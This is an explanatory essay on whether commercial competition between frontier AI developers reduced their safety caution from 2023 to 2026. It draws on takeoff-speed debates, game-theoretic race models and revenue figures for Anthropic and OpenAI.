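# Commercial race pressure and the caution of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

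## The prediction that gradual AI progress would weaken caution

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to their models and compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. Several also warn that more powerful models could do enormous harm, for instance by helping people build weapons or by acting outside human control. Safety work takes time and money, so a company that does more of it may fall behind a rival that does less. Race pressure is the resulting incentive to be less cautious.

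Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people who studied the long-run risks of AI had spent years arguing about how the technology would arrive. Some expected a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones. Others expected steady improvement, with weaker systems earning large sums along the way. A few in this second group inferred that the early revenue would attract competitors, and that competition would make developers less careful. Events since 2023 offer the first real chance to check this prediction, but people made it loosely and in pieces, and the same discussions produced good arguments for the opposite conclusion.

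### Gradual and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project from around 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured its speed by the time between the first near-human system and either a system far beyond human ability in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all productive work. A fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades.

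In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for whether AI takeoff is slow. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling also doubles output. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff. That is a little under 3% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than historical growth.

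Christiano expected gradual progress because whoever can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that machine would still be worth a great deal. Defenders of fast takeoff pointed to human evolution, where a modest step beyond our chimpanzee-like ancestors greatly increased what the species could do. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas AI researchers will select for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should rise without a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. If he is right, customers will be paying for weak AI well before strong AI exists. In a later exchange, he put the probability of fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%.

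The word "slow" has caused much confusion. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that early AI tools speed up AI research a little, better ones speed it up more, and near-human ones do most of the research, so the last stages can go by very quickly. "Gradual" is a better word because it means that progress is continuous and widely visible, and that weaker systems matter economically before the most powerful ones exist, however few years the process takes.

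Christiano's test can also miss gradual progress altogether. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, if AI starts at 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows 3%, AI is still under a tenth of the economy after two years. It is nearly half a year later, and total output grows fivefold in the year after that. When the first one-year doubling begins, output has grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the test would record a fast takeoff even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate throughout.

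World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so nobody can yet say how Christiano's test will come out. The prediction about caution can be tested without that result, because it requires only pre-transformative revenue, meaning money that AI earns before it has changed the growth rate or structure of the whole economy.

### Where the prediction came from

The oldest part of this prediction comes from the essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who thought a slow takeoff was more likely to lead to a "multipolar" world, with many powerful AI systems and owners, than to a world with only one. They reasoned that a company that developed a human-level system would probably license copies for many uses, and that its competitors would have time to develop comparable alternatives. They did not say that the competitors would become careless, and on balance they preferred a slow takeoff.

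JP Addison (2021), in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, suggested that gradual AI progress with several competing developers would make it harder to get leading laboratories to care about safety, because they would "become increasingly economically incentivized to ignore it". For years he had expected a fast takeoff with a single winner, and had thought the task was to get the leading laboratories concerned about safety in advance, but he was now "at least half-persuaded" of the slow, multipolar picture. The remark is one line in a list of notes he posted on 25 August 2021 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He hedged it with "seems" and asked readers whether anything was wrong with the analysis.

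A commenter called Mauricio asked why laboratories would have any such incentive. Addison replied with a hypothetical case in which a safe system costs 10% more than an unsafe one. He thought a few leading laboratories, "not yet ruthlessly optimized", could probably be persuaded to pay the difference. A trillion-dollar company would need a great deal of public pressure, he argued, because its leaders had risen by watching costs of that size closely. In the same comment, he acknowledged that safety might instead help a company create market value, and said he was unsure what he thought about that.

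Mauricio, though sceptical, did the most to assemble the argument. He had already agreed that races to the bottom look more dangerous under slow takeoff, because more actors have reason to compete if AI looks useful earlier. On 29 August he summarized what Addison might have in mind. In his summary, a slow takeoff gives companies time to create and sell applications of systems that fall just short of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work). The companies are therefore large at the crucial moment, and large companies are less willing to cut profits for safety. He put question marks in place of a reason why size would have that effect, then suggested two possibilities. Shareholders who can see what AI is worth might choose or push executives to maximize profit, or competition might intensify until only companies with such executives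 stay ahead. He then listed several objections, and Addison replied that it all seemed reasonable.

That exchange comes closest to a full statement of the prediction from before 2023, though no single text of the period appears to set out the whole argument. Even Mauricio's version doesn't mention that growing revenue would make each month of delay more expensive, which looks important in light of later events. Nobody in the thread said how large the effect would be or when it would appear. The prediction was a tentative worry, and it doesn't deserve the credit or blame that a worked-out forecast would.

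### The opposite prediction

The thread also contains an equally good argument that gradual progress would leave caution intact or strengthen it. Mauricio began by comparing the worst case of a slow takeoff with a fast one. In that worst case, companies persuade customers and regulators to stop caring about safety, and so face almost no outside pressure. They would face almost none in a fast takeoff either, because nobody outside would have time to react. On this reasoning, a slow takeoff makes the problem no harder than a fast one would.

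Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. They want products that work as intended and talented staff, some of whom care about safety. Mauricio added that a company caught hiding a risk may attract more scrutiny than if it had said nothing. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who answered Addison in the same thread, mentioned that companies want to keep control of their AI systems, along with legal risk, reputation and "employees who care about their children". Gradual progress helps because weaker systems will misbehave in ways that annoy customers, and industry will then work on the problem for commercial reasons.

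The argument from warnings is probably the strongest. If progress is gradual, small and medium-sized accidents can frighten people while there is still time to change laws and buying habits, and companies that foresee this will take some care in advance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made rough estimates of similar effects. They thought safety research could become several times more valuable once researchers know what kind of system they have to make safe. They also thought public concern could match or exceed concern about climate change, which might multiply the total amount of safety work by hundreds. Christiano also expected policy-makers to have time to understand what was happening, but warned that the world would be changing so quickly that "we could easily drop the ball". A later essay, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, extends the argument beyond developers. If AI tools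 spread widely before the most dangerous stage, they could improve government decisions and defences against biological attack. They could also help people make weapons and misinformation, but the essay concludes that the benefits would be larger.

Mauricio made two further suggestions. A slow takeoff might make shareholders so rich that an extra dollar would mean less to them, and they would then be more willing to spend on safety. Or economies of scale might let one developer build a large enough lead, well before AGI, that it could slow down without being overtaken.

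These arguments also have weaknesses. Gradual progress produces warnings, but it also produces a long run of systems that cause no catastrophe, and each of them makes the next look safer than it may be. A laboratory that moves in small steps may examine each one less closely than it would examine a single large step. Rich shareholders who no longer need the money may still refuse to let their company fall out of the race. The suggestion about a long lead is the most interesting because it starts from the same early revenue as the pessimistic prediction. That revenue can attract rivals or pay for a lead that no rival closes, and nothing in the 2021 thread establishes which would happen.

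### The case for hurrying

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the safest path combines short timelines with a slow takeoff, so that AGI arrives soon and then improves gradually. Part of the reasoning is that reaching AGI early leaves less time for a compute overhang to build up. An overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a new method could exploit at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. Altman also thought that shorter timelines make coordination easier. Supporters add that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, since researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and use each generation to help make the next one safe.

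The case for reaching AGI sooner relies on something close to the pessimistic prediction that gradual progress would weaken caution. Its proponents argue that coordination is easiest now because there are only a handful of leading laboratories, that stronger commercial incentives may bring in more, and that today's developers may be more cautious than later ones. They expect caution to decline and conclude that it would be better for AGI to arrive before that happens.

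One objection is that a company can choose only how fast it moves, not the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* raises a more specific objection. In its admittedly simple model, short timelines can go together with softer takeoffs, but *shortening* timelines by investing more will probably make takeoff faster. A developer who accepts Altman's argument can still sincerely describe a quick release as a safety measure, so the speed of a release between 2023 and 2026 does not by itself show whether its developer was careless.

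### Four claims that evidence can test

The original prediction compares a world with gradual AI takeoff to one with fast takeoff. Only one of these will ever exist, so a testable version has to compare earlier years with later ones, and developers under heavy pressure with developers under less. This version consists of four claims.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
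|---|---|---|
| AI earns large sums before it transforms the economy | Developers' sales reach tens of billions of dollars while world growth stays near its usual rate | Sales stay small until a sudden jump in capability |
| The money intensifies competition | More developers reach the frontier after the revenue appears, leads shorten, customers switch suppliers | One developer pulls far ahead, or rivals give up |
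| Delay becomes more costly | A late release loses customers, contracts or staff for good, and executives name rivals as a reason to ship | Developers postpone releases and keep their customers and funding |
| Developers give up less for safety | Testing time shrinks, commitments loosen and models ship with known problems, most of all where rivals are close | Developers hold back finished models, or pay for more testing, while rivals gain |

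The claim about revenue is the easiest to check, although investors can put large sums into AI long before customers do. A company relying on investors who expect future sales faces somewhat different pressure from one protecting existing sales. If several developers were already racing before any of them earned much, revenue did not start the race, though it may have made it worse.

The reasoning is weakest on delay. A three-month delay costs a developer $30 million if its product earns $10 million a month, and $3 billion if it earns $1 billion a month. In both cases the developer loses a quarter of a year's sales, and a company a hundred times larger can bear a loss a hundred times larger, so growth in revenue does not by itself make waiting harder. Addison answered this objection with a guess about the temperament of people who run very large companies. A stronger answer is that customers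 who leave during the delay may never come back, or that the developer has borrowed against sales it has not yet made. Evidence that higher revenue makes delay harder therefore has to show a lasting loss, and large revenue figures do not show one. Formal models of races differ, depending on their assumptions, on whether a developer facing such a loss would choose to be less careful.

Revenue, competition and the cost of delay could all rise while developers grow more careful, in which case the last step of the prediction would be wrong. Caution could also fall for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a change of government policy or an honest judgment that earlier fears were exaggerated.

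### What counts as caution

Caution here means the speed, revenue or capability a developer gives up to reduce the risk of harm. This is close to the "alignment tax", an idea Byrnes brought into the 2021 thread. Suppose a developer needs resources *U* (money, time, computing power or testing) to build an AI that does some task unsafely, and *S* to build one that does it safely. The tax is *S* − *U*, or (*S* − *U*)/*U* as a proportion. Addison's example was a tax of 10%. Byrnes thought that developers might all accept a 1% tax, but that a demand for a hundred times the computing power plus three extra years of tests before release was much less promising.

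The tax is how much a developer would need to spend to make a model safe, while caution is how much it does spend. Either can change without the other. If researchers find a cheaper way to make a model safe, a developer can spend less without running more risk. If models become more dangerous, six weeks of testing may cover much less of what needs testing than it once did. A fall in spending or testing time is therefore evidence of weaker caution only if the need for it has not fallen as well.

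A company gives up very little by issuing a public warning about its technology. The warning may even bring in money, since saying that a product could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and it may attract recruits and the goodwill of regulators. Executives can sincerely believe the warning and still ship on schedule. Published safety policies are better evidence of caution, because a company that breaks or rewrites one in public is embarrassed and may lose trust. But a policy is mostly a promise to give something up later, if a model turns out to be dangerous in some specified way. Until a model meets that condition, the promise may have required nothing of the company beyond staff to write it and tests to look for the danger. A company shows how cautious it is when the condition is met and a rival is close behind, because it must then either keep the promise or change the policy.

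Lost revenue alone does not show that a developer delayed a model for safety. Developers also postpone models because they are short of chips, because the product does not work yet, or because a better one is nearly ready. These delays also lose revenue, and companies have a strong incentive to describe them afterwards as caution.

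## How competition can reduce or increase caution

Since 2013, economists and AI risk researchers have built mathematical models of developers who can get ahead by taking less care. The models are far too simple to forecast what a particular company will do, but they show which assumptions the prediction that competition reduces caution depends on. Small changes to those assumptions can reverse the result.

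### A race with one prize at the end

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between zero and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

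A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers cutting it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than seeing a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds a risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*); if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%.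 With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

A high *μ* means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, and it always lowers the risk. To their surprise, Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity and *μ* = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
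|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its precautions therefore fall towards zero when the second team is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams gamble and strong teams take care. This is the only case in which adding teams can reduce the danger rather than increase it. If skill matters enough, the risk falls because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win.

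The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the competitor with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its terms, a race is "decisive" if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and drop their precautions. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. The competitors in the paper are states, but the reasoning does not require them to be.

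Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because everyone can see how effort turns into success. Gradual AI progress consists largely of such iterations, so it could make races more decisive, which usually makes them more dangerous.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contradicts another assumption of the pessimistic prediction, that money makes a race worse. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the balance towards speed, much as in the 2013 model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of disaster, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, it raises the risk. In that crowded field, reaching AGI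 would leave the firms worse off on average, but they still race. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Early revenue could therefore make developers safer if it goes to a few established companies, and less safe if it draws in many new ones.

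### Income before the finish

In the 2013 race model, developers earn nothing until one of them wins, which ends the race. In a gradual takeoff, they earn money throughout, because they sell each AI system while they build the next. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that AI development may become a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another with no end point. They thought such companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

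*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines both kinds of reward in a simulation of AI development, with a payment to the fastest player in each round and a large prize at the end of many rounds. Unsafe players avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, and an inspector may catch them. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In one set of runs, the final prize is 10,000 and the payment for each round is 4. The prize is worth 100 a round if development takes 100 rounds, far more than the regular payment, but only 0.01 a round if it takes a million, which makes the regular payment nearly all that matters.

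In the short race, players ignore safety unless the risk is very high. If unsafe players move one and a half times as fast, everyone would be better off taking precautions once the chance of a setback passes 33%, but players take them only above 78%. In the long race, safe players do better as long as setbacks or inspections are likely enough. Income along the way can make developers more careful because they have something to lose before the finish.

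That reassurance holds only if AGI is far away, or at least if developers think it is. A company that expects AGI within a few years may believe that a much larger reward is close, even if it already has large sales.

### Two firms in a growing market

This invented example isolates the effect of current sales. Two firms are each about to release a model and can test it thoroughly or hastily. The market is worth 10*k*. If the firms make the same choice, each gets 5*k*. If only one is hasty, it reaches customers first and takes 8*k*, leaving 2*k* for its rival. Accidents cost a firm 1 on average if it was thorough and *L* if it was hasty. The table shows what a firm earns.

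| | Rival is thorough | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is thorough | 5*k* − 1 | 2*k* − 1 |
| Firm is hasty | 8*k* − *L* | 5*k* − *L* |

Haste adds 3*k* to sales and *L* − 1 to the cost of accidents, whatever the rival does. It is therefore the better choice whenever *L* is below 3*k* + 1.

Take *k* = 1 and *L* = 3. The threshold is 4, so both firms rush and earn 2 each, although both would have earned 4 by testing thoroughly. If *L* rises to 5, it exceeds the threshold and both firms test. Now let the market double, so that *k* = 2, while accidents cost the same. The threshold rises to 7 and both firms rush again. Each earns 5, which is more than the 4 it earned in the smaller market but less than the 9 it would have earned if both had tested thoroughly. Because profits rise as caution falls, shareholders could not tell from the accounts that the firms had missed out on higher profits.

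Gradual takeoff can make the firms in this example more or less cautious. It raises *k* as customers buy weaker systems, and it can raise *L* as incidents with those systems lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost contracts. *L* must rise by 3 to offset each increase of 1 in *k*. If accident costs had risen from 5 to 8 while the market doubled, both firms would have kept testing.

The pressure depends on the sales that a slower firm loses, not on total revenue. The 3 in the formula comes from the share of the market that moves from one firm to the other. If a lone hasty firm could take only 6*k*, the threshold would be *k* + 1, and both firms would test at *L* = 5 even after the market doubled.

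The example also holds *L* fixed as the market grows, which may be wrong. A bad enough accident could destroy a firm's whole business, and the loss would be greater for a larger business. If *L* were always 5*k*, doubling the market would raise *L* from 5 to 10, which is still above the threshold, so both firms would keep testing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this possibility into a much fuller model. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each chooses how fast to advance. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate *α*, while its rival's progress lowers the firm's profit at a smaller rate *β*. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level safety research can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

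The result depends on how the effective rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the rate is below 0.5, both firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains from a brief pause. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint.

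If every profit in this model were ten times larger, both cutoffs would stay the same, because a disaster would also destroy ten times as much. The cutoffs depend on the proportional gain from the next step in capability, not on the size of the market. The pessimistic prediction must therefore also assume that sales grow faster than what developers stand to lose from an accident. This seems plausible for harm to outsiders and for fines that a legislature has fixed in advance, but less plausible for an accident that would close the company.

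### Liability, regulation, reputation and customers

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom, even though they also profit from reaching the market early. They thought the most likely answer was that an established industry already pays for more of the harm it causes, through regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. In the two-firm example, these pressures raise *L* or reduce the sales that a hasty firm can take from a careful one. They gave reasons to think each of these pressures is weaker for AI.

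Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the damage, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose hasty testing carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 10,000 worth of damage. The expected damage is 100, but if the firm is worth 200 and loses everything, its own expected loss is only 2. With *k* = 1 it would still rush. Liability falls furthest short for the worst accidents. Some harms are also so diffuse that no court could trace them to one developer. Askell and colleagues gave the example of declining trust in online information.

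Regulation can act before anyone is hurt, by forbidding hasty releases or fining companies for them. It can also leave the companies better off. In the example with *k* = 1 and *L* = 3, a fine of 2 for haste raises *L* to 5. Both firms then test, neither pays the fine, and each earns 4 instead of 2. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that a company may ask for common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. But regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and badly designed rules could increase the danger. Askell and colleagues also warned that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

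Reputation and customer choice depend on what people can observe, and a buyer cannot inspect a large neural network for faults any more than an airline passenger can inspect aviation software. Customers can wait and see which products fail, but that helps little if the first serious failure is irreversible. Many of the people at risk are not customers. An accident may also damage the whole industry's reputation, in which case careful companies share the loss with the careless one.

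Most of these pressures work better if progress is gradual, because outsiders then have time to react to weaker products. Askell and colleagues agreed, but warned that progress can be continuous and still too fast for courts and regulators. For example, a three-year court case may end two years after the developer withdrew the model in question.

### Trust between rivals

In the two-firm example, a rival's promise to test makes no difference, because rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Real developers compete repeatedly, which gives promises some force. With *k* = 1 and *L* = 3, a firm that rushes while its rival tests earns 5 in that round, one more than it would by testing. If the rival then rushes in every later round, the firm earns 2 a round instead of 4. Unless it cares very little about the future, it does better to keep testing. Gradual takeoff provides the many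 rounds needed for this threat of retaliation to work, though the threat weakens if both firms think the next release may be the last that matters.

Whether competing firms stop in time also depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can permanently stop development, when the risk is high enough that each is willing to stop if the other does. If a firm notices immediately that its rival has stopped, the two develop the technology only up to a definite limit. If it takes long enough to find out, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. Information about rivals helps in this model but often hurts in the 2013 model, because the teams there choose only once and cannot respond to one another.

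Transparency still has limits. Fudenberg and Koh found that when each firm has only moderate trust in the other's good sense, slightly faster news can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Secrecy about unfinished models can also weaken restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then survives only if the delay before deployment is short, since a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before anyone responds.

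A firm that slows down alone cannot count on its rivals to follow. In one numerical example, a leader that waits for safety research while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. Both firms would be better off if both waited, but the small loss from going first is enough to prevent that. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by assuming that a firm can credibly commit to caution. Its rivals then have less to fear from taking their time, so they slow down too.

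There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are weak evidence about executives with billions of dollars at stake, but they suggest that a company that has just lost its lead deserves as much attention as the leader.

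### The race to the top

Some developers think competition itself can increase caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top" and gave an example from hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he wrote, the other companies "become much more interested" almost without fail. He has sometimes seen customers and the media produce the same effect.

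The two-firm example shows how this could work without any law or promise. Suppose a lone careful firm attracts recruits and customers worth 2 away from its hasty rival. Rushing is then worth 2 less than before, and the threshold falls from 3*k* + 1 to 3*k* − 1. With *k* = 1 and *L* = 3, both firms used to rush, but now both test, even though neither gains a recruiting advantage when both follow the same practice. If the market doubles and those recruits and customers are still worth 2, the threshold rises to 5 and both firms rush again.

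The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and that cost a rival little. A company that is losing researchers can publish a safety policy within months, but it will be much slower to copy a practice that means giving up a quarter's sales. Amodei's account also lacks a comparison with what rivals would have done anyway, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. It is still first-hand testimony about a real market, because few researchers can build frontier models and companies compete hard for them.

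Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but doubted that the signal about what matters to recruits was always accurate. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which may mislead rivals. He still thought the effects were usually good.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so that it can also race to the top, and that rivals respond by joining both races. Amodei concedes much of this. He wrote that a leading company can pull others upward more strongly but that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He maintains that the benefit has outweighed the harm, and says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz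 replied that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when it required a near-term sacrifice and sometimes has not, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

The disagreement is partly about whether a careful developer has to lead. Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works when the careful developer is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to settle for second place, or a share of first, where a company could set an example without advancing the frontier. But in the 2013 model, a close second makes the leader cut its precautions, so a careful company in that position could add to the pressure it hopes to relieve.

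## Revenue, spending and the cost of a delay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what a developer loses by waiting. Anthropic filed this prospectus for its public share sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Companies write prospectuses to attract buyers, but investors can sue over false statements in them, so the figures are more reliable than the earlier leaks and rounded claims. OpenAI was still private, so outsiders had to rely on its own statements and on press reports.

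### Revenue from 2023 to 2026

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a period, while a run rate is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Because Anthropic was growing so fast, its run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, almost twice the $4.59 billion it booked that year.

Anthropic's booked figures come from its filings, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic revised S-1* summarize. A consultancy compiled most of the run rates in Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. For OpenAI, Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* repeats Reuters' figures for 2024 and 2025. The run rates come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025), the business magazine Inc. Russia, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3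 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

| Year | Anthropic, booked revenue | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, revenue for the year | OpenAI, run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | $87 million (January), $1 billion (December) | $3.7 billion (press report) | $5.5 billion (end of year) |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $9 billion (end of year) | Over $12 billion (forecast, press report) | $13 billion (August, company statement) |
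| 2026 | $33.24 billion (nine months) | $47 billion (late May) | – | $50 billion (October, unnamed source) |

The last OpenAI figure in the table is the least reliable. One unnamed person told Reuters what OpenAI had told investors, including that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had already reported a figure near $70 billion in late September. Both reports can be right only if they measured different things.

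Anthropic and OpenAI may also count sales differently. Futurum warned that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes its sales look larger beside those of companies that subtract partners' fees. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and that Anthropic paid the platforms roughly $351 million in fees. Subtracting those fees would lower its 2025 revenue by less than 8%, a small change when revenue is growing twelvefold.

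Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second (up 144%) and $16.96 billion in the third (up 47%).

### Why this revenue is still pre-transformative

Anthropic's third-quarter sales multiplied by four, plus OpenAI's reported $50 billion, come to about $118 billion a year. World output is well over $100 trillion, so this is about 0.1% of it. That overstates the two companies' share, because output measures the value each company adds, while sales also include what it spent on chips and electricity from other companies. A Reuters report on the listing, *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), credits AI with boosting economic growth, but the boost is far below the 19% a year that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires.

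Businesses have adopted AI widely but not yet deeply. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, as did more than 30% of the large companies in the Global 2000. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, $100,000 is 0.001% of those sales. About 250 customers spent $10 million or more.

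Revenue may understate how much work AI does, since prices have fallen steeply. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites data from the investment research firm Morningstar, which put the price of AI text processing at $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in autumn 2026. The same spending would therefore have bought 34 times as much. AI is also used much more heavily at the companies that build it than in the rest of the economy. Anthropic said in its amended filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. If AI were doing a comparable share of work across the whole economy, growth statistics would almost certainly show it, and they do not.

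The claim that AI would earn large sums before transforming the economy has therefore held up, though the gap between the two may be short. Growth of 47% a quarter is nearly fivefold a year, and at that rate a sector that started at 0.1% of world output would reach about 10% in three years. This is not a forecast, since Anthropic's growth had already slowed sharply, but it shows how quickly AI revenue could become large enough to change world output.

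### Closer rivals and shorter leads

In 2024, AI developers were racing with investors' money and, in Google's case, profits from older businesses; revenue did not start the competition. Weber and Renbarger wrote in September 2025 that, a year earlier, the contest could have been seen as one between Google and OpenAI with its partner Microsoft. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were wildcards, and Anthropic, whose 2024 revenue was only $386 million, was one of several smaller players.

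Revenue helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's run rate was more than five times Anthropic's. Anthropic's run rate had reached $5 billion by August 2025, according to a company statement reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, and OpenAI's was then 2.6 times as large. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $68 billion, above the lower of the two reported figures for OpenAI and about level with the higher.

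This growth attracted investors. In September 2025 Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion and raised $13 billion. In May 2026 it raised another $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion. It spent much of this money on computing power to train and run its next models. This supports the second claim, that revenue intensifies competition, but mostly because an existing competitor grew stronger. Weber and Renbarger counted five serious contenders in 2025, and all five were already in the field the year before. Whether money strengthens existing firms or brings in new ones matters because, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources lower the risk of disaster when firms are few and raise it when they are many. Nobody knows whether five firms count as few or many in this model.

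The technical lead also changed hands quickly. After Google released its Gemini 3 model in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. The company paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to internal memos described in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, with a lead that "could be fleeting". Mowshowitz wrote in his commentary on the prospectus that in the third quarter users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By late October he thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release.

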